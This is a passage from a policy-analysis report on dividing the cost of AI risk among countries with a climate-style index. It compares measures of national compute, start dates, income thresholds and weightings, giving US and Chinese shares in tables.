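The companies that build the most advanced models use a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute, all American, together used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, scientific work and systems that select the posts and advertisements people see. An index limited to frontier compute, strictly defined, would leave out much of this.

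One way to measure national compute is to assign each model's training compute to its developer's country and add up the results. Poleg does this in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using Epoch's database of notable models. He groups estimated training compute by year of publication and splits a multinational model's compute equally among its countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

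The method counts only models with a published estimate of training compute, and Epoch AI says it has limited data for closed models after early 2025. There were no usable estimates for the closed models that lead the field in 2026. Chinese developers have released many of their best models openly, often with technical reports, while the leading American companies disclose less. A total based on published estimates therefore probably understates the American share, and the error grows as secrecy increases.

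An Institute for Progress estimate, reported by ServerNews, can serve as a rough substitute. It puts the American advantage over China in compute available for training at about 16 to 1. If the two countries have nearly all such compute, the United States has about 94% and China about 6%. But this estimate measures the ability to train models, not how companies used that ability.

Counting models is simpler but worse, because a company that releases one design in six sizes gets six times the credit of a company that releases only the largest. Counting only models above some level of training compute would fix that but require the same missing estimates.

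Measuring how much compute each country's residents use would require data that no one appears to publish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of use by leading developers, not by the people who send requests to their models. A survey of how many people in each country use AI wouldn't be enough, because a programmer running several agents all day may need thousands of times as much compute as someone who asks for a recipe.

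### A data centre in Batam

The American cloud company Oracle has a data centre at Batam in Indonesia, and its tenants are likely to be Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Suppose the site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would be 0.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or a quarter of a percentage point in an equally weighted index. It could count towards the share of the United States as the owner's home country, Indonesia as the host, or China as the likely user.

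The location rule assigns the data centre's compute to Indonesia. Indonesian officials can inspect the building, tax it and cut off its electricity, and an observer can find it without seeing any contracts. But Indonesia may have no say in how the chips are used, which is a larger problem for poor states that host foreign data centres.

The owner rule assigns the Batam compute to the United States, because Oracle decides whom to serve and earns the rent, and the US government has authority over Oracle. Epoch AI follows this rule in its ownership data, counting rented compute as the cloud company's. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns. That lease may not have been for Batam, but its cancellation shows that an owner's government can affect who uses chips abroad.

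The user rule assigns the compute to China if the tenants are Chinese. This rule best fits the idea that responsibility comes from creating risk, because the tenant chooses whether to train a model and what to train it for. But the tenant also has customers, and if a Chinese company in Batam runs a chatbot for people in Brazil, a rule based on the final user would assign the compute to Brazil, whose residents have no control over how safe the chatbot is.

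These choices are familiar from climate policy, where a factory's emissions can be attributed to the country that makes the goods or the country that buys them. Baer and colleagues counted emissions where they occurred, largely because the data were better. The same reason favours counting compute by location, since data centres are hard to hide and cloud contracts are mostly secret. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a cluster's location doesn't establish who uses it.

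The user rule raises China's share. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute, mostly from three sites in Johor, Malaysia. If the 10% of world compute located inside China is the other four-fifths, Chinese companies use about 12.5% of the world's total. No comparable figure exists for the United States, because its cloud companies serve both foreign and domestic customers in many countries.

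The table combines each measure with the capacity shares from the reference case. All figures are percentages, and several are rough.

| Measure of compute | Date | US share | China share | US index | China index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by location, import data (reference case) | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72 | 10 | 46.5 | 14.3 |
| Clusters by location | May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 48.0 | 16.8 |
| Chips by owner | End of 2025 | At least 74 | 5 | At least 47.5 | 11.8 |
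| Chips by owner, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Unknown | 8 | Unknown | 13.3 |
| Chips by owner, in gigawatts | Early 2026 | Unknown | 11.5 | Unknown | 15.0 |
| Chips by company using them | November 2026 | Unknown | 12.5 | Unknown | 15.5 |
| Compute available for training | 2026 | 94 | 6 | 57.5 | 12.3 |

China's index share ranges from about 12% to 17%, depending on which measure of compute is used. The American share is close to 47% unless the index counts only training compute, which raises it about eleven points above the reference case. Where both shares are available, the American share is never much less than three times China's, so a better dataset is unlikely to reverse their order.

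The location rule could become less suitable as more companies build abroad. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that one planned phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi would have 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, about as much compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. G42, an Emirati company, will build the campus and operate it with American companies. The location rule would assign all of this compute to the United Arab Emirates.

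Counting compute by location also gives states a reason to move chips elsewhere. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, although American officials returned the applications without action. Those chips would have provided roughly as much compute as all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025, and none of it would have counted as China's. If governments ever used the index to send bills, it would need to count compute by ownership, or by some mixture of ownership and location.

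### An exemption for basic needs

The climate index exempts emissions below the development threshold, but the reference case does not apply this exemption to compute. If it did, the exempt fraction of a country's compute would equal the fraction of its income below the threshold.

With a threshold of $12,000, about 86% of American income ($73,840 of $85,800 per person) and about 58% of Chinese income ($15,700 of $27,100) is above the threshold. The formula therefore counts 62.0 of the 72 American points and 5.8 of the 10 Chinese points. If the other 18 points belong to countries like the "other high-income" group, where about 80% of income is above the threshold, 14.4 of them count. The total is then about 82, which gives the United States about 75% and China about 7%. If those countries instead resemble the upper-middle-income group, the shares are about 80% and 7.5%. With the older cluster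 data, the exemption gives the United States about 80% and China about 11%.

The exemption would move the index a few points in China's favour. The reason for it is much weaker than in the climate case, where the exemption protects basic needs. An Alibaba data centre doesn't do 42% of its computing for people below the threshold. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and they distribute their services according to demand and ability to pay.

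The formula would also raise China's responsibility for AI risk if farmers in Gansu became richer, even if nobody in China installed another chip. The farmers' higher incomes already increase China's capacity, so the index would count the same change twice.

The argument for exempting a basic amount of compute per person is better, since poor countries also need AI for clinics, schools and farm advice. The world total for the end of 2025 and the location shares above give about 2,500 H100-equivalents per million people worldwide, about 42,000 in the United States and about 1,400 in China. An allowance equal to the world average would remove all of China's compute from the index but leave 94% of US compute in it. No one knows how much compute a clinic or a school needs, so the allowance could not be based on evidence comparable to the poverty evidence behind the income threshold.

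An exemption for small clusters is easier to defend. An American export rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a very small cluster, the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. A similar threshold in the index would exempt a university laboratory in Accra or Ohio without an estimate of its users' incomes. The largest companies have most of the chips, so the exemption would hardly change national shares, and the reference case therefore omits it.

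### Firms or states

One objection to assigning responsibility to governments is that companies decide what to train and when to release it. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated developers most responsible, but they rated governments almost as responsible. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and participants saw one another's reasons before revising their ratings. Its definition of responsibility includes capability and obligation, so a government can score highly without training any models.

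The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks. The study describes this as a problem of incentives, because the people most exposed to harm are not best placed to prevent it. This is a reason not to assign compute to final users, who would then be held responsible for dangers that other people created.

Assigning a share to the state doesn't excuse the companies. Most climate obligations also fall on governments, which pass the cost on to power stations and drivers through taxes and regulations. The United States could pay its share of an AI burden from general taxes or charge Google and Microsoft for each chip they run. The second option would answer most of the objection, and it seems fairer, since a nurse in Ohio has little influence over how much compute Google buys.

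States are useful payers because they have powers that companies lack, such as the power to license data centres, demand safety tests and negotiate with one another. These powers can extend abroad. The export rule, for example, covers chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent from firms that may be neither Chinese nor American. A small host country has much less influence over a foreign company. The objection is therefore stronger for Indonesia than for the United States, and it counts against the location rule more than against the index as a whole.

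### Compute as a measure of benefit and risk

The main problem with an index based on compute is that the amount it charges a country may have little connection to the danger. It may also charge countries for doing something useful, but that alone doesn't rule it out, since motor insurers do the same to drivers.

Much of the world's compute does work that few people would call a frontier risk. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that about half of Meta's chips supported its recommender systems in mid-2025. Compute used to test model safety also counts in full, so a country could increase its obligations by investing in safety.

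Compute is also only loosely related to capability. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese models only about 6.5 months behind American ones, despite the 16-to-1 gap in training compute. It attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If risk depends on what a model can do, China's share of the risk could be much larger than its share of the chips. But compute also determines how many copies of a model can run at once, so a country with a slightly weaker model and far fewer chips may still create less danger overall.

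A more detailed index could discount harmless uses, but someone would have to check what the chips were doing. The American export rule already attempts this by exempting compute used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems". ChinaTalk warns that the exemption could become a large loophole, because the government must decide what counts as recommending and then verify it. One company runs the two biggest Johor sites and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could plausibly say that its chips rank videos, and an inspector outside the building could not tell whether they also trained a language model. Discounts for medical research or safety testing would be just as hard to verify, so for now an index has to count every unit of compute equally.

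## How the start date changes the responsibility shares

The import data behind the reference case cover compute since 2022, a year that wasn't chosen for fairness. The climate index needed a more deliberate choice, because countries that industrialised early have a larger share of the world's emissions if the count starts in 1850 rather than 1990. For AI, the start date makes very little difference, because nearly all compute use has happened in the last few years.

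### Three start dates for emissions

Athanasiou and colleagues calculated the climate index with start dates of 1850, 1950 and 1990, and gave a reason for each. By about 1850, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had reached significant levels, and no plausible data go back further. Starting in 1950 keeps responsibility within a human lifetime and avoids some of the problems caused when wars redraw borders. The 1990 date comes from the original index and is roughly when serious climate negotiations began.

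They consider a 1990 start date hard to defend, because the climate convention dates from about that time and its text includes the word "historical". They accept that date only for an index that also counts capacity, since countries with high emissions before 1990 tend to be rich today.

An appendix to their report changes only the start date, keeping equal weights and a $7,500 threshold. It projects each country's index for 2025 as a percentage.

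| | Since 1990 | Since 1950 | Since 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.7 | 29.7 | 30.5 |
| EU | 20.9 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| China | 13.8 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Russia | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| India | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Moving the start date from 1990 to 1850 adds 2.8 points to the American index and subtracts 2.6 from China's. Capacity makes up half the index and doesn't depend on the start date, so the responsibility shares must have changed about twice as much, by more than five points each. On the most ambitious emissions pathway in the report, the change would add about 900 million tonnes to the cuts the United States owed in 2025 and remove about the same amount from China's.

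Most of the change comes from emissions between 1950 and 1990. The century before 1950 adds less than a point to any country's share in the table, because the world emitted so much less then. The 1990 column still counts methane and other gases from 1950 onward, so it only partly reflects a 1990 start.

### The cumulative-share formula

Suppose the world uses an amount c of compute this year and that yearly use has always grown by a factor g. Last year's use was then c/g, the year before's was c/g², and so on. These amounts add up to c × g/(g − 1). Everything before the last k years follows the same pattern but is smaller by a factor of g^k, so:

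share of the total from the last k years = 1 − g^(−k)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At that rate, the most recent year accounts for 80% of all the training compute ever used, and the most recent two years for 96%.

The computing capacity of the world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The table compares these rates with two others and with an illustrative emissions growth rate of 2% a year.

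| Measure | Yearly growth factor | Last year, % | Last two years, % | Last three years, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 | 80 | 96 | 99 |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.1 | 76 | 94 | 99 |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3 | 70 | 91 | 97 |
| Spending on training large models | 2.4 | 58 | 83 | 93 |
| Emissions growing 2% a year | 1.02 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

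The rate for notable models comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and the spending rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Spending rises more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computation every year, so an index based on spending would give earlier years somewhat more weight than one based on compute.

Growth has not been perfectly steady, but the actual totals come close to the formula. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 0.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022, 1.57 million at the end of 2023, 6.88 million at the end of 2024 and 17.07 million at the end of 2025. Of the 2025 total, 60% was added in 2025 and 31% in 2024, for a combined 91%, as the formula predicts.

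The formula also limits how much the start date can matter. If a later start date leaves out a fraction f of the total, then:

share with the early start = f × share of the omitted years + (1 − f) × share with the later start

The two results therefore differ by f (the fraction of the total left out) times the difference between a country's share in the omitted years and its share afterwards, which can never be more than f. With 3.3-fold annual growth, a count from 2023 to the end of 2026 leaves out 3.3^(−4), or 0.8%, of the total. A country that owned every AI chip in the world before 2023 and none since would lose only 0.8 percentage points of responsibility from the later start, or 0.4 points in an equally weighted index.

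This limit can only shrink, because the amount of compute from before 2023 is fixed while the cumulative total grows every year. The total would keep growing even if companies stopped expanding their data centres.

### American and Chinese shares from four start dates

An AI index could plausibly start in any of four years. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition system, set off the current wave of work on neural networks. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much a language model could improve by being made larger. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that acknowledged the risk of serious harm from the most capable models. The argument for 2023 is closest to the argument for counting greenhouse gas emissions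 from 1990, which is that governments knew about the risk by then.

Growth trends give a rough estimate of each country's yearly training compute. Epoch AI compared China's top ten models by training compute at any given time with the top ten from elsewhere. Since late 2021, training compute has grown 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese group and 4.8-fold a year for the other. In January 2025, the Chinese group would have needed two more years of growth at its 2.9-fold rate to reach the other group's level, so the other group was using about 8.4 times (2.9²) as much compute.

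If a group's compute grows smoothly and has now reached a yearly rate r, its total over the last n years is r × (1 − g^(−n)) / ln g. For a count from January 2023 to January 2025, with China's final rate set at 1, the totals are:

China: (1 − 2.9^(−2)) / ln 2.9 = 0.83

Others: 8.41 × (1 − 4.8^(−2)) / ln 4.8 = 5.13

China's share is 0.83/5.96, or 13.9%. The table repeats this calculation for the other dates and extends both trends by a year. It treats all the leading models from outside China as American, which overstates the American share only slightly, judging by Poleg's totals. The last two columns count large models instead of adding up their compute. All figures are percentages.

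| Count starts | US, compute to Jan 2025 | China, compute to Jan 2025 | US, compute to Jan 2026 | China, compute to Jan 2026 | US, large models to Sept 2025 | China, large models to Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85.1 | 14.9 | 90.4 | 9.6 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| 2017 | 85.1 | 14.9 | 90.4 | 9.6 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| 2020 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 90.4 | 9.6 | 33.4 | 37.4 |
| 2023 | 86.1 | 13.9 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 34.0 | 40.3 |

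Moving the start from 2012 to 2023 lowers China's share of training compute by one percentage point in January 2025 and by 0.3 points a year later. Starting in 2017 instead of 2012 makes no visible difference. Stanford HAI estimates that training AlexNet emitted 0.01 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 emitted about 73,000 tonnes. Emissions are an imprecise measure of compute, but a decade of models like AlexNet would be too small to change the rounded shares.

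These shares are rough because the trends describe leading models, not every training run, and the 2026 columns depend on the trends continuing. The trends imply that the rest of the world was using about 14 times as much training compute as China at the start of 2026. The Institute for Progress later gave a similar ratio of 16 to 1, so extending the trends by a year seems reasonable. Epoch AI also reports another fit, in which Chinese compute grows 3.5-fold a year and China is only a year and a half behind. With that fit, China's share is 16.1% in January 2025, and a 2023 start lowers it by half a percentage point.

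### Counting models

Early years matter more in a count of models than in a total of compute, because the number of models grows more slowly than the compute used to train them. Epoch AI counts models that took more than 10²³ operations to train. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* equates that threshold to a cost of at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The count begins in late 2019, so start dates of 2012 and 2017 give the same result. By September 2025 it had reached 453, including 169 models from China and 151 from the United States. Most of the others came from countries with smaller AI industries or from developers in more than one country.

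About 40% of those models appeared in the final twelve months, compared with 70–80% of compute on the trends above. Developers had released 44 of them, or about a tenth, before 2023. Four of the 44 were Chinese, so a 2023 start raises China's share of the count by three points. But it lowers China's share of training compute, because Chinese developers have released many more models since 2022 but haven't increased the compute used to train them as fast as their American competitors have.

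The choice of list affects the shares more than the start date does. In the first nine months of 2025, Epoch AI counted about 62 large models from China and 42 from the United States. Stanford HAI, using Epoch's narrower list of notable models, counted 30 from China and 50 from the United States in all of 2025. Epoch AI introduces its count by stating that over half of large models are American and a quarter Chinese, which doesn't match the yearly data below it. The statement may be out of date, or Epoch AI may be counting models with developers in several countries as American.

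The models in the count also vary greatly in size. According to Epoch AI, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as training 5,000 models of the minimum size.

### The date of the calculation

In the table of start dates, one extra year of growth lowers China's share of training compute from 14.9% to 9.6%, five times the effect of moving the start date by eleven years. Under Epoch's other fit, the extra year lowers it by almost four percentage points.

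The next table repeats the calculation for chips by location, the measure in the reference case, and shows the American share of world compute in percent. The American shares of new compute come from Epoch's import data and are 61.5% for each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. Each year is weighted using Stanford HAI's totals up to the end of 2024 and Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. The total used for mid-2026 is 34.6 million, on the assumption that the stock was still tripling every year.

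| Count starts | Calculated at end of 2024 | Calculated at end of 2025 | Calculated in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61.5 | 68.4 | 72.4 |
| 2023 | 61.5 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| 2024 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| 2025 | | 72.0 | 75.2 |

The top right figure is close to the 72% in the reference case, which suggests that the assumed weights are about right. Moving the start from 2022 to 2023 changes the result by only a tenth of a point, while waiting from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2026 changes it by eleven points. With capacity held at 21%, the American index rises from 41.3% to 46.7% over those eighteen months, so the United States would owe $54 million more for each billion dollars of a common budget.

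These figures omit chips from before 2022. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, another analysis of Epoch's cluster data, finds that countries had more equal shares of compute before 2020, so an earlier start should lower the American share, though not by much. Even if companies had installed as many H100-equivalents before 2022 as during 2022, all of them outside the United States, the American share in mid-2026 would fall by 0.6 points.

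Old data cause a much larger error than a late start date. If total compute to date grows g-fold each year, a start date n years ago leaves out a fraction g^(−n) of the total, which is tiny when growth is fast. Data that are k years old leave out 1 − g^(−k), which is large. At 3.3-fold annual growth, figures from six months ago leave out 45% of the compute to date, and figures from a year ago leave out 70%.

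The United Nations sets its members' shares of the regular budget for three years at a time. An AI index updated on that schedule would leave out 97% of the compute by the end of each period. If emissions grew at 2% a year, an emissions index with the same delay would leave out 6% of emissions. Incomes also change slowly, so the capacity half of the AI index could be updated every three years, but the responsibility half would need new figures at least once a year.

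Frequent updates would use less reliable figures, however, because the most recent data are usually the least complete. Stanford HAI warns that its estimates, which rely on company revenues and analysts' reports, show broad trends rather than exact counts. Its total for the end of 2025 is about three million H100-equivalents below Epoch's. That gap is larger than the world's stock in March 2024, so correcting one recent quarter could change national shares more than any decision about how much history to count.

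The update schedule would also affect how much countries pay. While the American share is rising, the United States would pay less and China more under an index that used old data than under one that used new data. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance when to update the index and whose figures to use.

### Discounting or averaging past years

The index could also give less weight to old compute. Companies retire old chips, and a chip that no longer runs creates no further risk, although a model trained on it may still be in use. If compute loses a fraction d of its value each year, the share of the total from the last k years becomes:

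1 − ((1 − d)/g)^k

Depreciation has the same effect as faster growth. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and loses half its value each year, the last year accounts for 85% of the total, compared with 70% without depreciation. For emissions growing at 2% a year, the same discount would raise the last year's share from 2% to 51% and remove most of the historical responsibility that the climate index was meant to capture.

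With a 50% annual discount, the American share of chips in mid-2026 rises from 72% to about 75%, and China's share of training compute in January 2025 falls from 14.9% to 13.3%. The discount has a larger effect on the model count. If 2025 models count in full, 2024 models count half and so on, China's share rises from 37% to 42%, while the American share rises by less than a point. The 50% rate is an assumption, but data on when owners shut clusters down could provide the real rate. Epoch AI's cluster data already has a field for decommissioning dates.

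The shares also depend on whether the index counts chips or their use. Emissions measure the fuel that power stations burned, and the closest equivalent for AI is chip-hours. A chip from 2023 that was still running in 2025 counts three times, once for each year of use. If all chips run equally hard, Stanford HAI's quarterly totals imply that 73% of the chip-hours from 2022 to 2025 were in 2025. The American share at the end of 2025 is about 65% by chip-hours and 68% by chips, because chip-hours give more weight to older chips, a smaller proportion of which are in the United States.

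Governments that wanted earlier years to count for more could average each country's yearly shares instead of adding up its compute, which would give every year the same weight. On the training trends, China's yearly share falls from 28% in 2022 to 19% in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Its average is 20%, compared with 14.5% for cumulative compute over the same three years. The start date would matter again under this method, since leaving out 2022 would lower China's average to 16%. But the method would give a year in which the world had 0.28 million H100-equivalents as much weight as one in which it had 20 million. If the purpose is to measure who creates the risk, it is hard to see why each of the earlier chips should count for so much more.

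## How the weights change the American and Chinese shares

Shifting all the weight from capacity to responsibility, which is measured by compute, raises the American share of the common bill from 21% to 72% and lowers China's from 18.5% to 10%. By contrast, moving the start date from 2012 to 2023 changes the American share by less than half a percentage point.

### Five weights

According to Epoch AI's import data, the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, leaving 18% for everyone else. The figures for dividing that remainder are rough. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's older data, gives the EU less than 5% and all other countries 5%. The table below uses 5% for the EU, assumes 1% for India and nothing for the low-income states, and leaves 12% for the rest. At equal weights, an error of one percentage point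 in any of these shares changes the corresponding index by half a point. All figures are percentages, and some columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Weight on responsibility | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.0 | 33.8 | 46.5 | 59.3 | 72.0 |
| China | 18.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| EU | 19.1 | 15.6 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| India | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
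| Low-income states | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Rest of the world | 39.3 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 12.0 |

The pattern is easier to see if the index formula is rearranged, with w as the weight on responsibility:

index = capacity share + w × (responsibility share − capacity share)

America's two component shares are 51 points apart, so moving ten points of weight to the component where its share is larger raises its index by 5.1 points. China's shares are only 8.5 points apart, and in the other direction, so the same change lowers its index by less than one point.

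China's share is therefore fairly stable in percentage points, but its bill falls by 46% from the first column to the last. The result also depends on the compute data. With Epoch's older cluster data, which gave China 15% of compute, its index would fall only from 18.5% to 15%. Epoch AI estimates that those data covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, which is another reason to prefer the import figures. With the ownership data, which gave Chinese companies about 5%, the index would fall to about 5%.

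The United States' share is the only one in the table that rises with the weight on responsibility. Everyone else in the table would pay less if responsibility counted for more and capacity for less, so they have a reason to argue for that, although a few small states that host many foreign chips might side with the United States. If responsibility had a weight above 57%, the United States would owe more than the rest of the world combined.

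Even a small responsibility weight can make the American index larger than the Chinese one when China has more capacity. With the original threshold of $7,500, China has slightly more capacity, but a weight of 1.3% is enough to put the United States ahead. With no threshold, it takes a weight of 7%.

### Why the weights mattered less for climate

Athanasiou and colleagues used equal weights throughout their 2014 report. The choice mattered little, because the two halves of the climate index mostly gave similar shares. For 2010 they put the United States at 37% of the world's responsibility and 29% of its capacity, so no choice of weights could have moved its index by more than eight points. The EU had 24% of responsibility and 30% of capacity, and the industrialised countries listed in the climate convention together had 82% and 79%.

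China was an exception of sorts, with 2% of responsibility and 6% of capacity. Its bill could have tripled, but from a small base.

The weights matter more in an AI index, because the United States' share of compute is over three times its share of capacity, and the gap is growing. The country received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill. If that continued for long enough, its share of all compute would approach 78%, and its share under the index could vary by 57 percentage points depending on the weights, instead of 51.

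### Ranking the choices

The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time from the reference case, in which the American index is 46.5% and the Chinese index is 14.3%. The weight stays at 50% in every row except the first. The last column in each pair gives the difference between the lowest and highest results, in percentage points.

| Choice | Alternatives | US index, % | US change | China index, % | China change |
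|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on responsibility | 0 to 100% | 21.0–72.0 | 51.0 | 10.0–18.5 | 8.5 |
| Compute measure | Location, clusters, ownership, use, training | 46.5–57.5 | 11.0 | 11.8–16.8 | 5.0 |
| Exchange rate | Purchasing power or market rates throughout | 46.5–56.0 | 9.5 | 9.5–14.3 | 4.8 |
| Threshold | None to $20,000 | 43.5–48.2 | 4.7 | 12.9–15.0 | 2.1 |
| Counting higher incomes more heavily | Flat or progressive | 46.5–49.5 | 3.0 | 11.7–14.3 | 2.6 |
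| Gini source | Surveys or pre-tax data | 45.6–46.5 | 0.9 | 14.3 | Under 0.1 |
| Start date | 2012 to 2023 | 46.2–46.6 | 0.4 | 14.1–14.3 | 0.2 |

China's start-date figures borrow the trends in training compute, because the import data quoted above don't give its share for each year.

The weight affects the American index far more than any other choice does. Even if negotiators considered only weights between 25% and 75%, the American index would range over 25.5 points. China's would range over 4.3, which is less than the effect of changing the compute measure or the exchange rate. American negotiators therefore have most to gain from arguing about principles, while Chinese negotiators could gain as much from arguing about data as about principles.

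The American range for the compute measure depends almost entirely on one estimate of the compute available for training, which gives the United States 94%. With the other measures that have a usable American figure, the country's index stays between 46.5% and 48%. Without the training estimate, the exchange rate would rank second.

The choice of measure could soon matter more for China. ServerNews reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Chinese companies' compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including an increase from 1 million to 2.8 million in the compute they rent abroad. Counting chips by location would then leave out almost a third of the compute they use, up from about a fifth. The forecast may be too high if the United States enforces its new export rule. But ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters already make up a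 third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

Smuggling adds a smaller uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 equals about 3% of the world's stock. If the import data missed all of them, China's responsibility would be three points higher, which would raise its index to about 15.8%.

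How these choices rank by their effect on the American index also depends on the weight given to responsibility, because choices about compute affect only the responsibility component and choices about income affect only the capacity component. Below a weight of about 46%, the choice of exchange rate changes the index more than the choice of compute measure. At 75%, the compute measure changes it by 16.5 points and the exchange rate by less than five.

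The table omits the option of measuring capacity by household consumption instead of GDP, because that requires consumption data for every country. Under this measure, China's capacity would be only about a fifth of America's. If the American share of world capacity rose to 40% as a result, as high as it goes under market exchange rates, China would have 8% of capacity and an index of 9%, more than five points below the reference case. A smaller American share would make China's index lower still. The definition of income therefore probably matters more for China than anything in the table except the weight.

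### Low, middle and high cases

The 2014 climate report calls the range of its results for each country an "equity band". The band runs from a low case, with no threshold and the latest start date, through a middle case with the flat count, to a high case with the progressive count and the earliest start date. The cases are named for the size of the American share, and China's share is largest in the low case.

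An AI version can use the same three treatments of income and ignore the start date. The table gives two sets of results, one with equal weights, as in the climate report, and one in which the weight on responsibility also rises from 25% to 50% to 75%. Each cell lists the percentages for the low, middle and high cases, in that order.

| | AI, equal weights | AI, weights of 25, 50 and 75% | Climate, projected for 2025 |
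|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.5, 46.5, 49.5 | 29.3, 46.5, 60.8 | 19.3, 29.7, 41.0 |
| China | 14.9, 14.3, 11.7 | 17.3, 14.3, 10.8 | 17.3, 11.5, 8.8 |
| EU | 9.8, 12.1, 13.2 | 12.1, 12.1, 9.1 | 17.0, 22.4, 22.8 |
| India | 4.7, 1.6, 0.8 | 6.6, 1.6, 0.9 | 4.6, 0.6, 0.1 |

With equal weights, the American range for AI is only six points wide, compared with almost 22 for climate. When the weights vary, the AI range widens to more than 31 points. Nearly all the disagreement about the American share of an AI burden is therefore about how to set the weights.

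Most of the range in the American share of the climate index comes from how income is treated. In an appendix to the 2014 report that changes only this treatment, the share rises from 20.8% with no threshold to 40.6% with the progressive count. The same change in the AI index has less than a third of the effect. One reason is that the climate threshold exempts poor people's emissions as well as their incomes, which changes both halves of the index, while the AI threshold changes only one.

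Counting high incomes more heavily raises the EU's share, while weighting responsibility more heavily lowers it. These effects cancel out between the low and middle cases, so the EU owes 12.1% in both. The United States owes 1.7 times as much as China in the low case with varying weights, and 5.6 times as much in the high case.

### Charging whoever creates the risk

The everyday argument for weighting responsibility is that people who make a mess should clean it up. Henry Shue, an American political philosopher, stated it more carefully in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). He argued that when one party takes an unfair advantage of others by imposing costs on them without their consent, those others are entitled to demand that it carry extra burdens at least as large as that advantage.

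AI already imposes costs, even though most of the harm that people fear from it hasn't happened, because precautions cost money now. Nobody in Kenya agreed to the training of a frontier model in Texas, but the Kenyan government may have to pay for better defences against the cyberattacks that such a model makes easier, even if the worst never comes.

The best-known objections to this argument come from climate ethics and have little force for AI. The philosopher Simon Caney set them out in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005): many past emitters are dead, many had no way of knowing that their emissions did harm, and some of today's emitters are too poor to pay. With AI, by contrast, companies installed most of the world's chips in the past two years, the biggest owners are among the richest firms in history, and several leading developers say publicly that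 their technology could be dangerous.

In AI, however, compute is a loose proxy for danger, so a state may pay for risks it didn't create. Much of the benefit from a state's compute also goes abroad. A German company that runs its accounts on an American model gains from chips in Virginia, but a high responsibility weight would charge the United States for those chips and charge Germany almost nothing. Someone who thinks beneficiaries should pay would want a lower weight, or a measure that counts compute by where its users are.

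The argument for a high weight on responsibility has to rest on fairness, because the weight would do little to discourage states from building up dangerous amounts of compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and that the hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. Suppose the United States adds 200,000 H100-equivalents to a world stock of 20 million. Its share of compute rises from 72% to about 72.3%, and its index at equal weights rises by 0.14 points. If the common budget is $1 billion a year, the United States pays an extra $1.4 million a year, or $7 a chip. The budget would have to be about $500 billion a year for the annual charge to reach a tenth of the chip's price.

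### Charging whoever can pay

Shue's second principle is that when several parties must all contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Equal payments would leave poor people without things they need, while rich people would hardly notice the loss. His third principle, that everyone should have an adequate minimum before others keep far more than enough, resembles the reasoning behind the development threshold.

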